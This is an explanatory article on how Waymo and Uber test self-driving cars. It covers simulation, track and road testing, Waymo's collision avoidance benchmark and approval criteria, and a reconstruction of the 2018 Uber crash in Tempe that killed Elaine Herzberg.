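# Exhaustive testing of self-driving cars at Waymo and Uber: what it takes, what it costs and what it cannot show

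## What it means to test a self-driving car exhaustively

A self-driving car drives itself through ordinary traffic, with nobody steering, braking or watching the road. Before a company runs such cars without a driver, it must establish that they are safe enough, usually by testing them on public roads, on private tracks and in computer simulation. People disagree about how much this testing can establish. Waymo and Uber, two American companies, each built a large testing programme, and much of the evidence comes from these.

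Waymo began in January 2009 as a project inside Google and became a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, in December 2016. In October 2020 it opened a service to the public without *safety drivers*, the people who sit in a test car to take over when the system errs. By June 2026 it had nearly 3,900 cars in ten US metropolitan areas and about 200 million *rider-only miles*, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the car. In November 2026 it suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them in that state. Uber ran its own programme from 2015. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and in 2020 Uber sold the programme to Aurora Innovation, whose co-founder Chris Urmson had been chief technology officer of Google's project.

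### From sensors to steering

The *automated driving system* is the sensors, computers and software that drive the car without a human. Its work has three steps, which *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) calls sense, plan and act. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect the surroundings, while satellite positioning and motion sensors locate the car. Software merges all this into one picture of the scene, which might include a kerb and a cyclist moving at 12 miles an hour. Planning software predicts where the cyclist and everyone else will go next and chooses a path that keeps clear of them. Control software turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking, and corrects the car when it drifts off the path.

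Mistakes in one part of this chain affect the parts that follow. If the sensing software mistakes the cyclist for a shadow, the planning software won't try to avoid the cyclist, however well the brakes work. Chakra notes that small errors in perception can lead to catastrophic failures of planning and control, and that flaws routinely occur where one component hands over to another. Testing each part separately is therefore not enough to test the car.

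The developer also chooses the system's *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours it is designed for. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, a paper by Waymo staff (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), reports that the company's ride-hailing domain in 2022 included dense city streets but not freeways or parking lots. A narrower domain shortens the list of situations that exhaustive testing has to cover. For example, if a developer rules out unprotected left turns (turns across oncoming traffic with no green arrow), nobody has to test them.

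It is hard to tell exactly where a domain ends, though. Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) give rain as an example in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, a report for the US road safety regulator (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, NHTSA). Droplets vary greatly in size and light rain shades into heavy, so a limit such as "no heavy rain" is hard to apply precisely. They add that the system should be able to identify whether it is inside its domain, so this ability also needs testing.

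### Where the tests happen

Most tests run a *scenario*, which is a description of a traffic situation that includes the road, the other road users and their movements. In one of Thorn and colleagues' examples, the car has to merge at low speed into the next lane of a straight, flat road with a 45 mph limit, in daylight and dry conditions. Testers start with that lane empty, then add vehicles and narrow the gap between them until the car has no room to merge, and check whether it holds back.

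In public-road testing, a safety driver sits at the wheel while the car meets whatever is on the road, including things its developers never thought of. Track and simulation tests don't offer that. But on public roads testers can't choose a particular situation or repeat it exactly after changing the software, and most miles are uneventful. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts these long stretches of normal driving with short tests of critical scenarios on a track or in simulation. According to an early Waymo safety report, quoted in a Communications of the ACM column by a writer who works for Google, a car might drive hundreds of thousands of miles before encountering a pedestrian who suddenly emerges from beside a parked car.

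A *closed-course test* avoids the wait for a scenario to occur by chance. Staff stage it with real vehicles on a private track, using mannequins where a person would be at risk. The sensors, brakes and tyres are real, and staff can repeat the run from the same starting conditions. But setting up takes time and money, staff can't control the weather, and the site may lack a light rail line or a junction of the right shape. Some high-speed conflicts are too dangerous to stage, and the tests cover only scenarios that someone has thought of.

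*Simulation* means running the driving software in a computed or replayed traffic situation. A replay starts from sensor recordings from a real car on a road or track, and engineers can then change another vehicle's position or speed to make a collision harder to avoid. Simulated tests can run faster than real time and repeat exactly, and engineers can make a sensor fail mid-test without hurting anybody. But an unrealistic simulation can give misleading results. For example, real radar doesn't return a clean echo from every object, so a simulated radar that does will make the software look better than it is. Developers therefore run some scenarios both on the track and in the simulator and compare the outcomes.

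Simulation also makes it practical to repeat tests. A *release* is a fixed version of the driving software that the developer has approved for a given vehicle and operational design domain. A *regression test* is a rerun of earlier tests on a new release to see whether anything has become worse. Kusano and colleagues consider it infeasible to repeat a large number of track tests for each release, so Waymo runs its regression tests in simulation.

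In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must demonstrate sound design through all three kinds of test (simulation, track testing and real-world trials) and must keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft rules centred on the *safety case* (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Test results are part of that evidence, but someone must still explain why they show that the system is safe enough. If a defect comes to light after release, an American developer may have to issue a *software recall*, which is a defect report to NHTSA with a software update as the remedy.

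### Three meanings of "exhaustive"

People use the word "exhaustive" for three rather different ambitions, and it is worth keeping them apart.

Taken literally, testing a self-driving car exhaustively means testing it in every possible situation. Nobody can do this, because strictly speaking, moving a cyclist by a foot or the sun by a degree creates a new situation. Neither Waymo nor Uber claims to have done it. Kusano and colleagues write of a "potentially infinite number of operational scenarios" in which hazards may unfold, and they chose to prioritize breadth of coverage over trying every combination of details.

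A more modest goal is to test every *foreseeable condition*, meaning every condition that the developer could reasonably have listed and tested before release, such as rain, a child running out between parked cars, or a driver who jumps a red light. Waymo's papers describe roughly this goal, but in different words. Kusano and colleagues want scenarios that "might reasonably be expected to be encountered, even if rarely", while *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes tests across the "broad spectrum of conditions likely to be encountered" in the domain. The first wording more clearly covers rare events. For example, a mattress in the road is unlikely on any given trip, but a fleet that drives millions of miles should expect to meet one.

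"Exhaustive" can also mean testing every *kind* of situation at least once. The developer sorts situations into kinds, such as a car cutting across from the left or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and runs representative tests of each. A developer can finish this job and an outsider can check it, but its value depends on how the situations are sorted. A car that yields to a cyclist at noon may fail to detect the same cyclist against a low sun. If both situations count as one kind, the developer may test only at noon and miss the failure. Kusano and colleagues try to prevent this by including factors such as low sun, steep slopes and hidden objects in the scenario descriptions.

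A developer must aim to test at least every foreseeable situation, because a driverless car has no human driver to correct the software's mistakes. In a car with driver assistance, a human remains responsible for the driving and may catch a failure that the tests missed, though not reliably. A safety driver does the same in a test car. Without that person, the software has to handle a foreseeable but untested condition alone, and it first encounters that condition in traffic with passengers aboard.

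The software may handle a situation that is new to it, and driverless cars can also bring themselves to a safe stop when they detect a fault or recognize that they are outside the conditions they were designed for. But a system that has misread the scene may not detect the problem, and so may not stop the car. In that case the developer has exposed strangers to a risk that it could have found on a track or in a simulator.

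An *unforeseen condition* is one that was not on any test list when the developer approved the release. A condition can be both foreseeable and unforeseen if the developer could have listed it but didn't, which matters when assigning blame. A condition that no reasonable developer would have listed is a different problem, because preparing the list more carefully would not have helped.

### The four boxes of ISO 21448

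The car industry has its own way of laying out this ground. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has long had a standard, ISO 26262, for faults such as a failed circuit. ISO 21448 is for cars in which nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that preceded the published standard of 2022, deals with systems that work as built and still behave dangerously, because a sensor has limits or because the specification left something out. The standard divides scenarios by two questions, which *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) sets out: whether the scenario is known, and whether it causes hazardous behaviour. Two questions give four boxes, with an everyday example for each:

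| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A traffic light turns green and the car moves off correctly. | Ice covers a sensor, as the developer knows it can, and the car drives on half blind. |
| **Unknown** | A van comes past in a colour that no test included, and the car treats it like any other van. | The car passes an uncommon road sign that nobody thought to specify, and enters a closed lane. |

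A scenario is classed as hazardous here because of what the car does in it. Ice on the sensor is no longer hazardous once the developer fits a heater that works or makes the car pull over. Likewise, a software change can make a previously harmless scenario hazardous.

Developers can evaluate each known hazardous scenario and reduce its risk. They cannot do that for unknown hazardous scenarios, so they search for them, and then use statistics-based testing to argue that the danger from those they haven't found is acceptably low, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. The risk that remains after all tests and fixes is called the *residual risk*.

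The size of a box represents the number of scenarios in it and is a poor measure of danger, because one common scenario that ends in a high-speed crash can add more risk than a thousand that end in a scraped bumper. The standard also doesn't specify how large the hazardous boxes are. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk, but finds no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the whole scheme assumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before the cars go into service.

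### Where the disagreements lie

Waymo holds that broad testing before release and monitoring afterwards are together enough to justify putting cars on the road without drivers. Critics reply that no amount of test driving can prove a car safe. Others argue that developers should prove safety from the system's design and use tests mainly to check that the real car matches the proof.

They disagree on four points. The first is whether any set of tests can cover every foreseeable condition, even within a narrow domain. The second is the effect of major changes to the software, sensors or vehicle, after which earlier results may no longer apply to the car on the road. The third is whether passing the listed tests is evidence about anything not on the list, including unforeseen conditions. The fourth is how much the miles already driven without a human can settle.

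## How Waymo tests and why it holds that this is enough

Waymo claims to show an *absence of unreasonable risk* in its cars, which is how the car industry's standards define safety. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) points out that no activity is free of risk, so somebody has to judge how much is acceptable.

A hypothetical software release can show how Waymo makes that judgement. Suppose engineers rewrite the software for passing double-parked delivery trucks so that the car goes round them sooner. The steps this change would go through are Waymo's actual ones, though nearly everything public about them comes from Waymo's own staff. According to *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's summary of its approval process, the company runs the same analysis before any safety-relevant software update, any move into a new area and any new model of vehicle.

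### Staging scenes at Castle

According to Waymo's post on its collision testing, the most common way to build a test is to stage a scene on a track and record it with a car's sensors. Waymo does much of this at Castle, its 113-acre closed course. It took some of its early ideas from a list of 37 pre-crash situations that NHTSA had compiled from US crash data, including a driver running a red light and a car stopped in the lane ahead. By 2017 Waymo had staged more than 20,000 scenarios at Castle.

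For the delivery-truck release, the obvious danger is a person hidden by the truck. Waymo staged this danger when it prepared for driverless service in San Francisco, adding a scene in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked box truck into the car's path. Kusano and colleagues describe how a crew rehearses such scenes, at first with only one participant moving at a time. The crew marks the last point at which the car can brake and a line that the other participants must not cross. On the day of the test, everybody keeps a safe distance.

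Engineers create the near miss in the simulator, because the recording of the staged scene doesn't contain one. They make the pedestrian jump later or land closer to the car, so one staged scene can yield many tests. The software still receives real sensor data, including its noise.

### Simulated drives

Staged scenes test only situations that someone thought to stage, so Waymo also runs the candidate software through recordings of ordinary drives. It uses these runs, which it calls *simulated deployments*, to estimate how the release would perform in driverless service. Staff count the collisions, the trips the car fails to finish and the traffic rules it breaks. In 2020 Waymo was simulating millions of miles a day, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*.

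When engineers replay a recorded drive with new software, the other people in the recording still react to the car as it behaved originally. If the new software pulls out round the truck two seconds earlier, the oncoming driver won't respond. Engineers have to replace that driver with a model of how a human would have responded, and Waymo concedes a "fair degree of uncertainty" about such models.

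The other kind of simulated deployment needs much less guesswork. A safety driver takes the candidate release onto public roads, and engineers simulate only what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of an early round, counting both real contacts and those the simulation predicted. The cars never hit a fixed object or left the road, both of which human drivers commonly do. They did collide in difficult situations that other drivers had caused. This method is more credible than replay because the real car does nearly all of the driving, but it can't cover nearly as many miles. Waymo considers neither method sufficient alone.

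Recorded drives also contain only situations that Waymo's cars have encountered. The Waymo World Model generates new scenes; Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) dates it to 6 February 2026. It is an adaptation of Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge, varied collection of videos and produces interactive 3D surroundings. Waymo trained it further to output lidar data as well as camera images. An engineer can change the car's route, rearrange the road and the people on it, or type a request for fog or nightfall. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into an estimate of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place. Waymo (2026) shows examples including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

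This could greatly widen the range of tests, but it is hard to say how far to trust the results. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how closely the generated scenes match real ones, and for the rarest scenes, such as a tornado, there are hardly any real lidar recordings to compare them with. Bloomberg reports that Waymo uses the model to train its software, while Waymo also presents it as a stricter safety benchmark. If Waymo uses it for both, the software may learn the model's quirks and do better in the test than it would on the street.

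*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a check for a more specific fault, in which a model leaves out a crash that should have happened. Reviewers watched clips that various models had generated from 100 source videos, without knowing which model had made each clip. They noted whether a collision occurred and, if not, how it was avoided. Their categories included a driver steering away, a road user fading out of the picture and the scene freezing. A simulator with this fault would hide failures, because the car can't hit a cyclist who has vanished. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention such a check.

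### Collision Avoidance Testing

In each scenario of *Collision Avoidance Testing*, the best documented of Waymo's tests, another road user makes a surprising mistake and the car has to brake or swerve. Engineers compare the outcome with what an attentive human driver would have achieved from the same position. Kusano and colleagues published the method in 2022, so its details may have changed since.

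To draw up the scenarios, staff combine types of road user with starting points, manoeuvres and traffic signals, then remove combinations that can't produce a conflict or that lie outside the operational design domain. They check the list against US crash databases to find any kinds of crash they have missed. Those databases contain little about the seconds before impact, so staff also use dashcam footage and studies that filmed ordinary people driving.

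Waymo adds test scenarios when it moves into a new city. Before going driverless in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it started with its list of scenarios for Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where it already ran a service, and looked for ways the new areas differed. Its test cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in these denser areas as in Chandler, and gatherings of more than 20 people were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. Staff therefore added pedestrians who break out of a crowd, scooter riders who suddenly leave a crosswalk, and the person behind the delivery truck.

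Some scenarios aren't worth running because any driver would avoid the crash, or none could, so the result doesn't distinguish a good driver from a mediocre one. To check that a group of scenarios does distinguish them, staff slow down the simulated human's reactions. If the slower version doesn't crash significantly more often, they add scenarios to the group until it does.

#### The reference driver

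The simulated human is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON is never drunk, tired or distracted. It doesn't react instantly, though. Its delay follows a straight line:

*response time = a + b × ramp-up time*

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. It is short when a child darts into the road and longer when a car drifts slowly over a lane marking. Researchers fitted the line to recordings of real drivers who were looking at the road. With invented values of 0.5 seconds for *a* and 0.8 for *b*, a ramp-up time of one second gives a response time of 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3 seconds.

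Waymo makes the test stricter or easier by changing *a*. At 30 mph, reducing *a* by 0.2 seconds lets the reference driver start braking almost nine feet earlier, so the reference driver avoids more crashes and is harder to match. Waymo uses a lower *a* for conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists than for conflicts with other vehicles.

NIEON also has an advantage that no human has, because the simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever turns out best. The standard is demanding in some ways, and Kusano and colleagues accept that the car can't beat it in every scenario.

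The test is lenient in one respect. *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, makes clear that NIEON inherits everything the Waymo car did before the conflict began. Suppose the new release approaches the delivery truck at 25 mph where a prudent person would have slowed to 15. NIEON then starts at 25 mph too, and if both hit the pedestrian, the comparison is a tie, although a prudent driver would have had time to stop. The test therefore measures how well the car responds once a conflict has begun, and Waymo needs other evidence of how well it avoids conflicts in the first place.

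#### Scoring

Engineers run each scenario with the candidate release and with NIEON, and count collisions and *serious injury events*. The collision count excludes those in which the car was stationary or was hit only from behind. A serious injury event is a crash in which the predicted probability of a serious injury passes a threshold. The threshold is 5% for crashes between vehicles, 10% for most people outside a vehicle and 1.5% for child pedestrians.

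They then add up the results within groups such as "vehicle cutting across, perpendicular". In the 2022 version, the car had to do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in every group, and also across all vehicle scenarios and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios. The grouping is meant to stop a good record with cars from hiding a poor one with cyclists.

The scores depend on the simulator's accuracy. Before each launch of driverless operation, staff rerun about 70 of the scenarios on a track with the same software, and let the car hit soft mannequins if it fails to stop. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track did and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one. Waymo wants the simulator to err towards pessimism. But the check works only with soft targets, so it leaves out conflicts with other vehicles, which made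 up 52% of the scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix.

#### What Waymo has published

Kusano and colleagues report that the evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix covered more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and that the software met the criteria in all of them. They do not give scores for the individual groups.

They say more about what the list had missed. They looked at 419 occasions on which a safety driver had taken over and simulation predicted a collision that someone else had initiated. In 106 of these, or 25%, the situation wasn't in the database. Nearly half of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways that nobody had listed. Waymo takes this to mean that the list already covered most conflicts and that road testing added what was missing, as it is meant to. That seems a fair description of the process, but a quarter is a lot to miss after years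 of work on the list. Whether such a list can ever be complete is a separate dispute.

Interpreting the scores takes a lot of judgement. In one group of tests with pedestrians crossing ahead, the new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. On inspection, the old software had braked lightly and passed close by the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. Waymo regarded the new behaviour as more cautious. The group still met the criteria, so the company made no change.

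Scanlon and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on real crashes. They reconstructed fatal collisions from a ten-year period in Chandler and replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's error with the Waymo software. In 16 conflicts, the software prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the serious injury risk, and NIEON removed 84%. A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance, though injury risk was also lower with the software than with NIEON in all 16 conflicts.

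These figures predate Waymo's freeway service and most of the cities where it now operates, and its 2025 paper on approval gives no newer scores.

### The twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists everything that Waymo formally reviews before it approves a release.

| Criterion | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers have analysed hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and have reduced those above the risk target. |
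| Cybersecurity | Staff have rated how easily an attacker could exploit each weakness and how much harm would follow. |
| Verification and validation | The system meets its written requirements, and staff track the risk from any that it doesn't yet meet. |
| Collision avoidance testing | The car handles other people's surprising actions well enough in comparison with a reference driver. |
| Predicted collision risk | The expected collision rate at each level of severity compares acceptably with that of human drivers. |
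| Impeded progress | The car rarely stops wrongly, crawls or gets stranded, especially near fast roads. |
| Rules of the road compliance | The car obeys traffic law in scenario tests and in driving. |
| Vulnerable road users interactions | The car behaves well close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, on all the evidence from the other criteria. |
| High severity assessment | Tests cover the foreseeable situations that could injure people badly, and the car copes with them. |
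| Conservative severity estimates | Staff have judged each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly do, and have dealt with it. |
| Risk management | Managers have reviewed each remaining risk above "very low" and are resolving it on schedule. |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the cars in service works, and staff can suspend the service if they need to. |

Several of these concern the staff's work more than the car's driving. Under system safety, for example, reviewers check whether engineers have finished the planned analyses and acted on them. Collision avoidance testing is much as it was in 2022, except that Favarò and colleagues now describe minimum passing scores that vary between groups. Waymo doesn't publish those scores, so outsiders can't tell whether passing a group still requires matching the reference driver.

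*Predicted collision risk* covers some of what collision avoidance testing misses. The scenarios in that test aren't weighted by how often they occur, so 13,000 of them can't show how often the car will crash. To predict collision risk, staff estimate the number of collisions per million miles. Suppose that test cars with the delivery-truck release drive half a million miles and have one minor collision, and that simulation predicts four more if the safety drivers hadn't taken over. That makes five in half a million miles, or ten per million. Staff make such an estimate for each level of severity and compare it with a benchmark for human drivers, adjusted to make the two comparable. A car that approaches trucks too fast will do worse on this measure, even if it ties with NIEON in collision avoidance testing.

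Reviewers also consider how confident they are in the difference and whether the release does worse than its predecessors. Miles driven by earlier releases count towards the estimate if Waymo judges that the behaviour is still relevant. This gives Waymo far more data, but the prediction for a new release then rests partly on how older ones drove.

The *high severity assessment* focuses on situations where someone could be badly hurt. Reviewers look at how many of the reasonably foreseeable ones the tests cover and how the car performs in them, including cases where the car itself creates the conflict. They also try to judge how many remain undiscovered, partly from how often new ones still turn up. If one million miles of testing reveal twenty new dangerous situations and the next million reveal two, the team has probably found most of the common ones, but it has learned much less about a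 situation that arises once in a hundred million miles. Favarò and colleagues describe this part as a qualitative judgement of confidence, not a calculation.

Of the twelve criteria, this one most directly concerns the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448. The lack of published targets is also most visible here. Staff are to prioritize severe situations by frequency, but the paper gives the cut-off only as "X%".

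The paper gives no targets for the other criteria either. Favarò and colleagues explain that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but first need to discuss more precisely which measures to use. That order is reasonable, but for now readers know what Waymo measures and not what results it would reject. Another company could adopt all twelve criteria, set low targets and approve a much worse car.

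### From approval to the road

Each criterion has an owner inside Waymo, who writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board, made up of executives, decides. The same people set the targets before each evaluation starts, so nobody can quietly lower a target after seeing the result. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and Waymo has no formula that combines them. A single event can still stop a release, and Favarò and colleagues say this has happened.

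The board also decides how to release the software. It might install the delivery-truck release in a few cars in one city, watch them, and then extend it in stages. It sets a maximum mileage for the fleet and divides those miles among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one.

The cap limits the expected harm from a wrong prediction by limiting how far the cars drive, though it doesn't make them any safer per mile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Waymo predicts 0.05 serious injuries per million miles. Over two million miles, the expected number is 0.1. If the true rate is three times the prediction, the expected number is still only 0.3, and Waymo has a chance to notice the error before the cars have driven fifty million miles.

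After release, Waymo's field safety programme lets employees, passengers and members of the public report problems, and engineers on call around the clock can take some or all of the cars off the road. Waymo's staff argue that this sets the company apart from an ordinary carmaker, which loses control of its cars once it sells them. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it can see a problem early and restrict every affected car. It then adds new conflicts from the road to its scenario database and tests the next release against them.

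### Why several imperfect methods might be enough

Waymo acknowledges that each of its methods misses some problems, but argues that they miss different ones. Hazard analysis, for example, covers the sensor failures that collision avoidance testing ignores. Replay can reveal a problem that nobody thought to stage, and driving with a safety driver doesn't depend on a model of the whole drive. To do much harm, a dangerous fault would have to go undetected by all of these methods and then by the monitoring of a small first rollout. Waymo holds that the methods together keep the residual risk acceptable. It also cites its crash record without drivers as confirmation that its predictions come true.

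I think this is a serious argument, and it is how people justify many other complex systems that nobody can test completely.

 

Combining test methods helps most when they miss different faults. If three methods each miss one dangerous fault in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does when they all miss the same faults. Waymo's methods fall somewhere between these cases. Collision avoidance testing, replay and the reconstruction of takeovers all use simulation, and the last two also need a model of how people would have reacted. An error in how the simulator represents wet roads, for example, could distort the results of all three. The track reruns, the miles with a safety driver and the monitoring after release are valuable largely because they use real cars on real surfaces.

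Monitoring is also limited, because it finds a fault only after the fault appears in traffic. That is tolerable if the first sign is a car hesitating beside a truck, but much less so if it is an injured pedestrian. The recalls of 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of how well monitoring, the last layer, works.

### Who marks the tests

Waymo sets its own tests, grades them and decides what counts as a pass. In 2020 it described its collision avoidance scenarios and metrics as proprietary. It published the metrics and the pass mark for that test two years later, but its 2025 paper gives no targets for any of the twelve criteria. Waymo employees also developed NIEON, the company's human benchmark. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents a newer model of how people avoid crashes, has four co-authors who worked for Waymo, and the company paid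 for part of the research at Delft University of Technology. This doesn't show that the tests are lenient, but a company that needs to launch on time has reasons to prefer tests it can pass, and outsiders can't check whether those reasons influenced Waymo's.

Waymo replies in part that it has published its methods, in more detail than it was obliged to, so that others can criticize them. It also points to its safety case, which has a branch for each of the twelve criteria, with arguments that the criterion is reasonable and evidence that the method behind it works. People tend to fill safety cases with favourable evidence and leave out the rest, a known weakness that Favarò and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper. To counter this, Waymo has the case written by safety experts who didn't develop or run the methods, and another reviewer checks it for bias. However, all of these people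 work for Waymo, and the paper explains the approach but doesn't include the safety case itself.

Waymo (2024) also announced that an outside company, the German testing and certification firm TÜV SÜD, had reviewed its programme for working with police, fire and ambulance crews. Waymo (2025) later reported that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere respond when a car requests help with a confusing scene. The auditors read policies, interviewed employees and spent several days watching the remote staff at work. They concluded that both programmes followed the guidance of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, and that the safety case programme also met an international standard for safety cases.

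These audits answer part of the objection, because they are evidence that Waymo does what it says it does, which an outsider couldn't otherwise know. But the auditors examined procedures, not how well a release drives, and much of the guidance they applied came from the industry. Following good procedure also doesn't guarantee a good result. In March 2026 Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a confused Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The remote staff didn't get the car out of the way, and a police officer climbed in and drove it off.

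Outsiders can test how a car drives without seeing the company's software or knowing how it works. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports one such trial, in which an automated car drove laps of the Mcity test track among other traffic. The testers recorded several kinds of crash. One problem appeared only when a merging vehicle was in a particular position relative to the car, which a list of set scenarios could easily have missed. In other crashes the car had the right of way and didn't yield, even to drivers who plainly weren't going to stop. Such a trial would let someone other than Waymo choose the conditions and count the failures, but the audits Waymo has announced don't include one.

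## How Uber tested, and the death in Tempe in 2018

Uber put unfinished software on public roads and relied on safety drivers to catch its mistakes. The argument for testing this way is that real traffic contains situations no test list includes, and a company encounters them sooner the more it drives. Brad Templeton, once a consultant to Google's car project, makes a similar argument in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. He expects safety to improve mostly with miles on real roads, at least in the early years, because those miles reveal problems to fix. He says some of the learning should happen in simulators and on test tracks, but he considers these less effective and isn't sure they will ever match real roads. The calculation implied by his title is that driverless cars will one day save so many lives that having them sooner justifies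 some risk during development.

In November 2017, Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars to concentrate on development and testing. That autumn it also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

### Uber's programme

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined Uber's testing programme after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest public account of the programme. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people and tested in Pittsburgh, San Francisco, Toronto and two Arizona cities, Tempe and Scottsdale. Tempe alone had 40 cars and 254 safety drivers. The cars were Volvo XC90s, to which Uber had added lidar, radars,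 cameras and its own software.

In Tempe, Uber's operational design domain consisted of routes it had mapped in advance. The cars drove them at up to 45 mph, by day and night, in any weather except heavy rain or snow. By March 2018 they had driven one of these routes, an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe, about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if they completed the loop each time.

Uber's crash record before then gave no sign that the software had a serious problem with pedestrians. From September 2016 until the fatal crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle ran into the Uber car. In two more, passing pedestrians vandalized stationary cars. The Uber car hit something in the other two: once it struck a bent bollard in a bicycle lane, and once the safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked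 car.

Uber also had a test track. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, new safety drivers trained there and on public roads, practising how to respond to cyclists, animals, jaywalkers and drivers who ignored the rules. On the track, motorized dummies stood in for pedestrians. After at least three weeks of training, a safety driver was supposed to watch the road with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, ready to take over at once.

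Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified note-taking, and it gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019).

### The last six seconds

On the evening of Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber car was on its second lap of the Tempe loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, a wide road with a 45 mph limit. The road was dry and had working street lights, but there was no crosswalk where she was crossing. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's data and a camera facing the safety driver.

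| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Events in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | Not yet detected | None | The safety driver looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The car is doing 44 mph. |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Lidar detects her for the first time. |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
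| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | The car is 243 feet from the point of impact. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and driving along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer round her. |
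| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round her is no longer possible. A one-second delay before any hard braking begins. |
| about 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The safety driver looks up. |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The delay ends. An alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown. |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The safety driver turns the wheel. |
| 0 | | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

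The car slowed slightly in the final seconds, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene.

### Why the software never saw her crossing

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop, which would have taken about 2.1 seconds of full braking from 44 mph. But the software failed to predict correctly where she would go.

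Uber's software made this prediction from the object's *goal* and its *tracking history*, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on how the software had classified the object. For example, the software generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

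When the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history. Suppose a woman is walking across the road at four feet per second, and the sensors record her position twice, a second apart. From the two positions, the software can calculate her direction and speed and predict that she will be in the car's lane three seconds later. But if it classifies her as a vehicle the first time and as an unknown object the second, it discards the first position and cannot detect from the second alone that she is moving.

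This happened to Herzberg repeatedly. Just after each change, the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up history, the software used the assumed goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Neither prediction put her in front of the Uber car until 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in its lane.

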